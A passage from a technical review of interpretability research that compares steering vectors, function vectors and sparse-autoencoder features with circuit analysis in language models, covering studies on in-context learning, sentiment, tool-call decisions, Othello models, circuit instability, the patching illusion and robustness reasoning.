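where L(Dθ) is the model's prediction error on the task when they steer with the rebuilt vector Dθ. This removed about 70 per cent of the active features in Gemma 1 2B and preserved the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features were clearly related to the task. The feature for opposites is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. Most of these features improved only one task when used alone for steering. Kharlapenko and colleagues then traced a circuit of features and found a second group, active earlier in the prompt, that detects which task the examples demonstrate. Disabling this second group also disabled the features that carry out the task.

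Here a direction, a set of features and a circuit fit together unusually well. But the match between the vector and its features is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method minimises a loss that does not reward staying close to the original vector. The method finds a few features that can reproduce the vector's effect, but the vector may have produced it through other features.

A function vector also encodes more than the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four Llama and Qwen models seven tasks, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same task, a function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to one from multiple choice.

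They also chose heads in a way that is closer to top-down work. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050, and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the two prompts shared a task, regardless of format. They called the summed output of the best heads a concept vector.

The two methods picked mostly different heads. Their top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model. But the rankings are related. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top-100 lists shared 28, while two random lists of that length would share about 10. Some of that overlap may arise because both kinds of head are in similar layers.

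To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B examples of opposites, then examples of English-to-French translation, then the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent and usually began the French translation. The table lists the token whose probability rose most when they added a vector for opposites, with the increase in percentage points.

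| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" (as in "sucré", French for "sweet"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the task. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when they differed. This resembles the difference between detecting a concept and steering with it, because the heads that represent a task most consistently are not the ones that most influence the answer. But concept vectors can also steer, so the heads do not divide cleanly into those that detect the task and those that affect the answer.

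### Induction heads and function-vector heads

For several years, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, the attention head in the induction circuit that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To measure this copying behavior, researchers show a model the same sequence of 50 random tokens twice. During the second pass, they record how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the current one the first time. But copying alone can't explain the answer "slow", because that word never appears in the examples.

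Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Yet in most models the function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two properties tend to occur together.

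This correlation had misled earlier researchers. Removing induction heads damages in-context learning, but mostly because some of them are also good function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as they did with random heads removed. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage.

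Earlier studies had also used "in-context learning" to mean how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most of the larger models, induction heads matter more for this improvement than function-vector heads do. Two teams using different definitions could therefore trace "in-context learning" to different heads and both be correct.

In the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads might do both jobs, with induction becoming harder to detect. But that explanation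 does not predict that heads scoring high only on the function-vector measure would matter a great deal, as they do.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used causal mediation, a form of activation patching, to find the heads that continue abstract patterns such as ABA. Symbol abstraction heads represent each token by its role in the pattern. Symbolic induction heads then predict the next role, much as ordinary induction heads predict the next token, and retrieval heads turn that role back into a token. Copying and abstract tasks may therefore be more closely related than the small overlap between their heads suggests.

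*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) found that a few heads in Gemma 4 26B, which processes images as well as text, carried nearly all the causal effect for a similar ability, matching items by how they relate to each other. These heads were organised in two stages, as the activations had already suggested. Removing the top three reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance, but when the model reasoned in writing first, it got every answer right without them. Circuit analysis and representation-level methods can thus give consistent results about one way of doing a task even when the model has another way of doing it.

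### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a single direction for positive and negative sentiment in several models, then traced a small number of attention heads and neurons that use it. The direction alone would not have revealed their other finding, that models collect sentiment at commas and names, which have no sentiment of their own, and that later components read it there.

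Brumley and colleagues studied a different task, which may explain why they found no small group of heads that could make a negative sentence continue positively. A few heads may be enough to carry a judgement of sentiment from one token to another, but writing a cheerful continuation involves many more choices. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the directions that worked best for detecting sentiment also differed from those that worked best for steering it.

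Fewer studies have applied both methods to more complex emotions. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) found directions in eight models for jealousy and two of its causes: another person's superiority and how much the area of comparison matters to oneself. Jealousy was roughly a weighted sum of the two. Shou and Guan did not look for a circuit because they considered circuit analysis too fine-grained for such concepts. They cite separate work that traced basic emotions such as joy and anger to particular neurons and heads, but do not compare those components with their own directions.

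### One decision to call a tool

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, applied all three methods to a single decision: whether a model uses a tool or answers in text. Qwen3 8B begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first token determines which it does. Changing one verb in the prompt could reverse the decision. The model called its file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function, but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. The team collected 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in such a verb and produced opposite decisions.

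They first computed a vector, the mean difference at the last token of the prompt at layer 24. On 200 held-out pairs, adding it made the model call the tool in every case where it had not, and subtracting it stopped every call. After they adjusted its length, the vector also worked perfectly for web searches, database queries and emails. It was less reliable in long simulated support conversations, where adding it turned 70 per cent of text replies into calls and subtracting it stopped 37 per cent of calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent.

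Gong and colleagues used transcoders to decompose the MLP blocks' output along the direction, and found that "discuss" had a larger effect than "write". The rest of the prompt, especially the formatting instructions for calls, already made a call likely. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral verb such as "handle" and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss". In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active for "discuss" contributed nearly twice as much as those more active for "write", mainly by making a call less likely. One of these features promoted words such as "none" and "nothing".

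The "tool-call vector" therefore mostly reflects the absence of a signal against calling a tool. A mean difference could not have shown this, because subtracting one average from the other gives the same vector whether "write" pushes toward a call or "discuss" pushes against one.

Gong and colleagues ranked features by how much they contributed to the direction, so some agreement between the features and the direction was guaranteed. Switching features off is a better test. Switching off the five strongest suppressors, out of 655,360 features, raised the tool-call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3 to 25.5 per cent, whereas switching off random features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5 per cent. Switching off those five moved the activation only 9 per cent of the way towards its value on "write" prompts. So they matter for the decision, but most of the direction comes from elsewhere.

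The search for a circuit was less successful. The algorithm ACDC selected 18 components that fully restored the model's preference for a call when they took their values from the "write" run. But random sets of 18 components restored 98 per cent of it. Gong and colleagues also ranked individual connections by edge attribution:

| Connections kept | Components included | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
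| 2,000 | 229 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 553 | 0.28 |
| 50,000 | 937 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1,075 | 0.81 |

The smallest of these circuits included all 18 components from the first search but recovered none of the behaviour. The largest included about nine tenths of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks.

Even two bottom-up measures gave different results for which heads mattered. One head in layer 33 added a lot directly to the marker's score, but copying its output from the "write" run into the "discuss" run changed only 5 per cent of decisions. A head in layer 25 added almost nothing directly, but copying its output changed 37 per cent of decisions because later components passed its effect on.

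The direction and the features agreed. The circuit results are compatible with both, since many components can contribute to one direction and many others can respond to it, but they add little independent support because no small circuit stood out. This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, who expect useful directions without an intelligible circuit behind them, although here the features made the direction's meaning much clearer.

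Suppression played the stronger role in all seven models that Gong and colleagues tested. However, what counts as a reason not to call a tool depends on the tool. Qwen3 8B called a file-writing tool on 4 per cent of requests to "review" code, but it called a tool for submitting reviews every time.

### Whether circuits predict where steering works

If a circuit identifies the components that produce a behaviour, it should also help predict where steering will work. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They traced circuits in runs without steering, unlike Cheng and colleagues, who used steered runs.

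They used 50 pairs of prompts for each of three behaviours: refusing, criticising work that the user praises, and answering in verse. The prompts in a pair differed by one word, such as "verse" instead of "prose". For each attention head, they patched its output from the verse run into the prose run and measured

effect = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

This scores the whole answer, which avoids the risk of finding heads that affect only its first word. They then steered the model through the highest-scoring heads and compared the results with those from other ways of choosing heads. The numbers below are the shares of answers that fully showed the behaviour while staying fluent and relevant, averaged over models, behaviours, steering strengths and numbers of heads.

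| How they chose the heads | Adding a mean difference | Substituting an average activation | Using a trained vector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Fast approximation to patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of a probe on each head | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Effect of switching each head off | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| At random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

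Patching was the best guide on average, and its advantage over probes was largest when the researchers added a mean difference. Circuit evidence therefore helps predict where a top-down vector will work, but the kind of evidence matters. Choosing heads by switching them off was no better overall than choosing at random. That test finds heads the model relies on, but some of them may be unable to push it towards the other answer.

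These averages include many weak and overly strong settings, so they partly reflect how carefully one has to tune the steering. With the right settings, the choice of heads often mattered little. In Qwen1.5 14B, adding the mean difference to every head at its normal strength succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent of cases for all three behaviours. For criticism, a random 3 per cent of heads could be enough. The prompts for that behaviour differed in, for example, whether the user loved or hated a poem, so steering mainly had to change whether the user's opinion seemed positive or negative. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that choosing heads carefully may matter more for subtler goals.

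These results also come from the same prompts used to select the heads. On new prompts, the best vectors succeeded in roughly 10 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model and behaviour.

*ChainSearch* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning on a synthetic task, chose which heads to steer by how well a mean-difference direction separated their activations. Steering these heads had no consistent advantage over steering random ones. But steering did not help consistently at any position tested, so the study is weak evidence about how to choose heads.

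Researchers can also predict how well steering will work without finding a circuit. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which token scores highest there. Across 24 simple concepts in five models, the lens's best accuracy for a concept had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well a mean difference could steer towards it. In Gemma 2 2B, the lens could not recover the answers to factual questions and word puzzles at the middle layer, and steering there had little effect, even though a small trained network could already recover many of the answers.

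*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a different pattern for function vectors, which can steer a model even where the logit lens cannot read the answer from them. The two results may be compatible. Billa built vectors for particular answers and measured the probability of those answers, which is closely related to what the lens measures. A function vector instead represents a task, and later layers still have to compute the answer.

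## Whether there is one right feature to find

Two methods can find the same feature only if there is a definite feature to find. Researchers have tested whether there is one by using networks and tasks where they know what to look for, and by searching for rival explanations that pass the same tests.

### What an Othello model represents

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20 per cent of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got only about 2 per cent wrong. Editing the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board made the model predict moves that were legal on that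 board. The model seemed to use a nonlinear representation of the board.

Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The model predicts moves for both players, so the relevant variable is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were about 99 per cent accurate, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's moves as expected.

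A little algebra shows why the first linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour c of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = t · m

The colour c is the product of t and m. No weighted sum of t and m equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if it can read both. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, which makes it look as if the model represents colour nonlinearly. On Black's turns c = m, and on White's turns c = −m, so a linear probe for colour works on either half of the data, but the probes for the two halves point in opposite directions.

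This is encouraging for convergence, because an apparent dispute about the form of a representation came from a badly chosen label. But "black" and "white" also described information that was in the model, and "mine" and "yours" are better mainly because later layers can use that distinction directly.

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 forum report on later circuit work, found that the model works out the board with many neurons that follow local rules, such as one covering a move to A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. It found no sign of a single procedure for the whole board. A large, untidy mechanism can therefore produce a clean direction, so failing to find a compact circuit is poor evidence that the direction is not real.

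### Locating variables known in advance

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a large language model, but researchers can propose a variable that a task seems to need and look for it. Mueller and colleagues built such tests into the *MIB* benchmark. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

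The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of perpendicular directions to maximise this score. Other methods trained a mask to select from ready-made units, such as dictionary features or single coordinates of the residual stream. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition that added two nonlinear versions of alignment search. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer.

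| Method | Position of the right answer in a list | A city's continent | A city's country | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 91 | 83 | 64 | 65 |
| Mask over stream coordinates | 73 | 80 | 59 | 58 |
| Mask over principal components | 74 | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| Mask over dictionary features | 65 | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Copying the whole activation | 68 | 62 | 53 | 45 |
| Alignment search with a simple nonlinear function | – | 89 | 79 | 65 |
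| Alignment search with a small network | 94 | 89 | 78 | – |

Dictionary features did no better than raw coordinates, which we have no reason to expect to be meaningful. This result counts against dictionaries, but it is little evidence that coordinates are meaningful, because a trained mask can combine many of them. Alignment search has a similar advantage because it learns its directions from the same effect that the test measures. Its high scores show that a suitable subspace exists, but not that the model uses it as a unit.

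The problem is worse for nonlinear methods. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model lacks. They ask for more controls. The Othello probe that could multiply t by m is a mild example.

The proposed variable may not exist in the model. Every method scored at chance on the carried one in Gemma 2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of it in Llama. They suggest that the models may add numbers in another way, or store the carried one in a form that these methods miss. If the models do add in another way, the methods would be right not to find a variable for the carried one.

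The benchmark also includes a model that its developers trained to identify indirect objects through a known circuit, so one can check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. The best method, which was gradient-based, had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random rankings. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.28. Yet in GPT-2 small, an ordinary model, exact patching found the circuits that behaved most like the full model on the same task. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may have lowered its score, and testing connections one at a time can miss effects that depend on several together. The two results also come from different models. Still, they suggest that a faithful circuit may not contain the right connections.

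One of Mueller and colleagues' tests combines the two approaches. Earlier circuit work on GPT-2 small had identified four attention heads that make the model less likely to repeat the name of the giver. Mueller and colleagues looked for directions inside the heads' outputs that separately carried the position of this name and the name itself. Directions found by alignment search predicted the model's preferences with mean squared errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that a circuit can narrow the search to a few heads, where directions can then distinguish two signals.

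### Separate when measured, mixed when steered

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the data more tightly by generating sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B and tested whether the features separated the four concepts.

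When the researchers only measured the features, most tracked a single concept, and simple classifiers could recover all the concepts from them almost perfectly. But it generally took about ten features to recover a concept as well as possible, so even a simple concept like tense had no single feature to find.

Steering gave a different result. For each concept, the researchers set the feature that correlated with it best to five times its highest normal activation. Probes at the last layer then measured how much every concept had changed. They defined

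selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the model and how strongly the concepts were correlated in the training data. The unintended changes therefore added up to more than the intended one. The target concept may still have changed more than any other single concept, but the features did not each control one concept cleanly.

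Each feature has side effects of its own, even when it doesn't interact with the others. To test whether interference between features explained these side effects, the researchers steered with two features at once. The combined effect matched the sum of their separate effects almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00.

This weakens one common argument for convergence. A direction and a dictionary feature that both detect the past tense may still change different things when a researcher steers with them. The size of the side effects is less certain, since five times the maximum is far outside normal use. But grammatical sentences with four labelled concepts should be an easy case, and natural concepts like honesty are unlikely to be easier to separate.

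### Counting the rival explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether two strategies give unique explanations, using networks small enough to check every possibility. The strategies roughly match the bottom-up and top-down approaches. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interprets its parts. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that could implement it.

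Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic can compute this in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check for each of the two acceptable combinations and accept either.

In one network, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search started from two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons, with at least one for each algorithm. A mapping is perfect if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching neurons, which is the standard that alignment search aims for.

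As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there is little evidence to rule out competing explanations. When the researchers trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to handle a very wide variety of text with the same components, which may rule out many more. But it is also vastly larger, which tends to increase the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues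 accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that somebody would have to show why.

Even given these objections, two different algorithms can both pass a strict causal test. A circuit that is faithful on a narrow task might therefore agree with a direction that fits one interpretation of the circuit, even though another interpretation fits just as well.

### Circuits and dictionaries that change on repetition

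Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search to see whether they get the same one, and often they don't. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept can change a circuit substantially. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces part of the problem to the importance scores, which varied from one input to the next even with exact patching, though it tested this only in GPT-2 small on two tasks. It also notes that the usual measures of stability treat all connections as equally important, so a circuit's most important connections might be stable even if the rest are not.

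Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found such a core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task like the induction circuit's, in which a model has to continue a sequence it saw earlier. They built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture as a control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

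The circuits for different bands were less specialised than they first looked. They contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, but connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same band also gave different connections that served the same function.

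The tests could detect real differences. When the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, the same tests correctly separated the two mechanisms. The result did depend on evaluating circuits strictly, though. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one outgoing connection in the circuit. Doing this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern. The circuits might also differ in ways the study didn't examine, such as which features they use inside a component.

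*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices that researchers could reasonably make differently, including the metric, prompts, patching method and circuit size. At a fixed size, the resulting circuits were more stable than random ones, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But functionally they agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (chance is 0). The study covers one model and one task.

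The two studies may not conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed only the tokens, whereas a new metric or patching method can change which behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Perhaps circuits found with different tokens are interchangeable as long as they are meant to explain the same behaviour. If so, a researcher who compares a circuit with a direction should first repeat the circuit search and keep only the connections that turn up in most runs, because otherwise some of the disagreement will be noise.

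Dictionaries have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. In one case, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of their features were more stable than those that keep only the k strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a list of the features the model really uses.

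Differences between dictionaries affect individual matches more than the overall comparison. If about ten features jointly encode tense, two dictionaries can divide that information differently and still contain nearly all of it. But a finding that a mean difference "is" feature 4,312 is weak until someone finds a similar feature in a retrained dictionary.

### One vector for four tasks

Many researchers expect directions to combine in a simple way. Hewitt quotes two such claims from Chris Olah of Anthropic: a model represents several features by adding their vectors, and it represents a stronger feature with a longer vector. The pair of vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated task is a counterexample to the first claim. Hewitt's single vector for four tasks contradicts the second, because its length alone determines which task it steers towards.

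Neither result is mysterious for a network with thresholds. To see how length could matter, let x be how far a vector pushes the activations along some direction, and suppose that three neurons jointly contribute

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This function is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, falls back to zero at x = 3, and remains zero after that. A push of 2 therefore has an effect that a push of 4 does not. Another group of neurons with higher thresholds could respond only to the stronger push and start a different behaviour.

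Suppose one vector in the pair adds 1 to x only and the other adds 1 to y only. A neuron with activation ReLU(x + y − 1) is inactive for either vector alone but active for their sum. Other neurons would have to suppress the two original tasks, but a large model has many candidates.

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make the desired answers likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. The results are enough to refute the claim that all directions combine simply. But training could search the whole activation space for directions with these odd properties, so the experiments don't show how often vectors computed from data have them. This may be uncommon, because Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of pairs of dictionary features added up almost exactly on the generated sentences. That was a much easier setting, however, and they measured the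 effects with probes at the last layer instead of judging the model's text.

Even if mean differences are no more natural than trained vectors, as Hewitt argues, agreement between a circuit and a mean difference is stronger evidence than agreement between a circuit and a vector trained to produce the same behaviour. The trained vector steers the model because it was optimised to do so. The mean difference comes from recorded activations, before anyone measures its effect, so if it steers the model in the expected way, that confirms a prediction that could have failed.

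*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends the earlier argument about a single metric to all the model's outputs at once. Adding a small multiple α of a vector v to the stream changes the outputs by approximately αJv, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each output changes with each coordinate of the stream. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no experiment on the outputs can distinguish them.

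The proof holds only if J's rank is lower than the width of the stream. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and about 128,000 outputs, so its dimensions alone don't guarantee this. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the effective rank is often lower. They also added random perpendicular vectors to the mean differences for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. Trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in a Qwen model, below 0.2, the usual cut-off for a negligible effect.

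We should expect this result even if exactly one direction controlled each trait. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it would have almost no component along the one that matters. The experiment shows that a steering vector can contain a lot of irrelevant material, which also fits the finding that different refusal vectors use interchangeable circuits. It doesn't show that there are many different features for politeness. Under the same approximation, we can choose the shortest vector with a given effect, which is unique and leaves out everything that doesn't affect the later layers.

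A second experiment compared mean differences with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the effects differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. In the most extreme case, two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in largely opposite directions but had similar effects. This would be remarkable if both had changed the sentiment strongly, but the statistic doesn't show whether they did. It measures only the difference between their effects, which would also be small if neither vector did much.

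### The patching illusion

So far the worry has been that several descriptions might be equally good. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a way for a causal test to favour a description that is wrong. It concerns patching a subspace, where a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

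where h′ comes from another run.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component reads it. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 in all ordinary text. The activation is therefore (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, and the model doesn't use either coordinate to respond to the concept.

We can also patch along v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two, from a run with the concept into a run without it. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its dot product with v is 1.41, so the patch adds 1.41 times v, or (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes too.

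A researcher could mistake v for the place where the model stores the concept, because v differs between the two runs and patching it changes the behaviour. The difference comes entirely from the first coordinate, while the effect comes entirely from the second. The patch activates a dormant pathway that the model never uses for this purpose. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and change nothing, so one warning sign is that patching a part has a larger effect than patching the whole.

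Makelov and colleagues found this problem both in theory and in practice, including in an MLP block of GPT-2 small during indirect object identification. They identified the directions with alignment search, which is especially prone to the problem because it looks for any direction that has the desired effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed alignment search, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations most people would consider correct can also meet it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions. Méloux and colleagues write that Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model, and that clarifying these goals resolved the debate.

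That may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model, since a dormant pathway can be a good way to change its behaviour. But it doesn't show whether two methods have found the same feature. A circuit traced in ordinary runs would correctly leave out the dormant pathway, and so would disagree with v.

In the example, the mean difference avoids the problem because it is (2, 0), with no component along the dormant coordinate. Patching along it has no effect, so the researcher learns that the model doesn't use this information. Probes are less safe, because patching along a probe's direction also changes any coordinates that the probe uses only to cancel noise. Even a mean difference can activate unusual pathways in later layers if it is added at many times its normal strength. Most of the agreement on natural behaviours involves mean differences, so this illusion is less of a concern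 there than for results from trained directions, although results that rely on strong steering are more exposed.

Makelov and colleagues also gave an example in which subspace patching worked. Earlier circuit analysis had shown which heads carry information about the position of a name, and a direction found there held up under further checks. They concluded that subspace patching needs more evidence than a change in behaviour, not that it is useless. Circuit analysis can supply some of that evidence.

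### When steering vectors are unreliable

Even genuine mean differences often steer inconsistently. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs for every behaviour it tested. On some inputs, the effect was the opposite of what was intended. Models were also easier to steer towards certain answer positions or tokens, so some of the apparent control over behaviour was control over the format of the answer.

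*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for the reasons, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a chat assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector v was the average of the activation differences δᵢ between matching and non-matching answers. Two properties predicted how reliably it would steer Llama 2 7B Chat. One was how closely the individual differences agreed with their average:

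agreement = average of cos(δᵢ, v)

If half the differences point along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1), for instance, their average points along (1, 1) and has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of them, so it matches neither group well. The thesis argues that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. This could happen when one label covers two separate features.

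The other predictor was how well the two kinds of answer separated along v. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detection is not the best for steering, because they compared different directions for the same concept, whereas the thesis compared mean differences for different behaviours. Behaviours that are easier to detect may also be easier to steer, even if the best direction for detecting each one is not the best for steering it.

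The thesis also compares steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one was usually hard to steer with the others. Steering reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the exact vector. This suggests that something definite underlies the easily steered behaviours, but not that any one vector identifies it exactly.

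Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow test. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered models during summarization and could control the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. But at high steering strengths, the summaries consistently became repetitive. A circuit traced from such runs might partly describe how strong steering degrades a model's output.

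What we call one behaviour may sometimes be two. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared what models report about their appetite for risk with the risks they take. They built vectors in nine ways for four models and applied each at the same strength during questionnaires and risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' reports were largely separate from those that changed their risk-taking. A circuit traced from a model's questionnaire answers could therefore point to a different feature than a direction computed from its choices, and both could be correct about what they measured.

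## How agreement and conflict should change confidence

If a circuit and a steering vector identify the same feature, that seems to be stronger evidence than either result alone. How much stronger depends on whether the two methods could have failed independently. Philosophers of science call this reasoning robustness analysis, and their examples from physics and biology apply well to interpretability.

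### Why independent agreement counts

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving or measuring it. If each of m independent methods misleads us with probability p, they all mislead us at once with probability

pᵐ

Two methods that each go wrong 30 per cent of the time therefore both go wrong only 9 per cent of the time. By contrast, a chain of m steps, all of which have to work, succeeds with probability

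(1 − p)ᵐ

Many interpretability findings depend on a series of steps. For example, a researcher picks contrasting texts, computes a direction, matches it to a dictionary feature, labels the feature, steers the model with it and grades its answers. If each of the six steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that all six are sound is only 74 per cent. Separate evidence for the same conclusion can make up for this, as long as it doesn't share the weak steps.

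Wimsatt also gives an example of agreement that misled people. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups over others, and nearly all the models implied that it seldom matters. But Wade tested this on flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm selection between individuals. He then found five unrealistic assumptions common among the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them.

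In interpretability, the most obvious shared assumption is that features are directions. Mean differences, linear probes and sparse autoencoders all depend on it, so their agreement can't support it. Circuit analysis also depends on it when the circuits are built from dictionary features, but not when they are built from attention heads or neurons.

### A worked example

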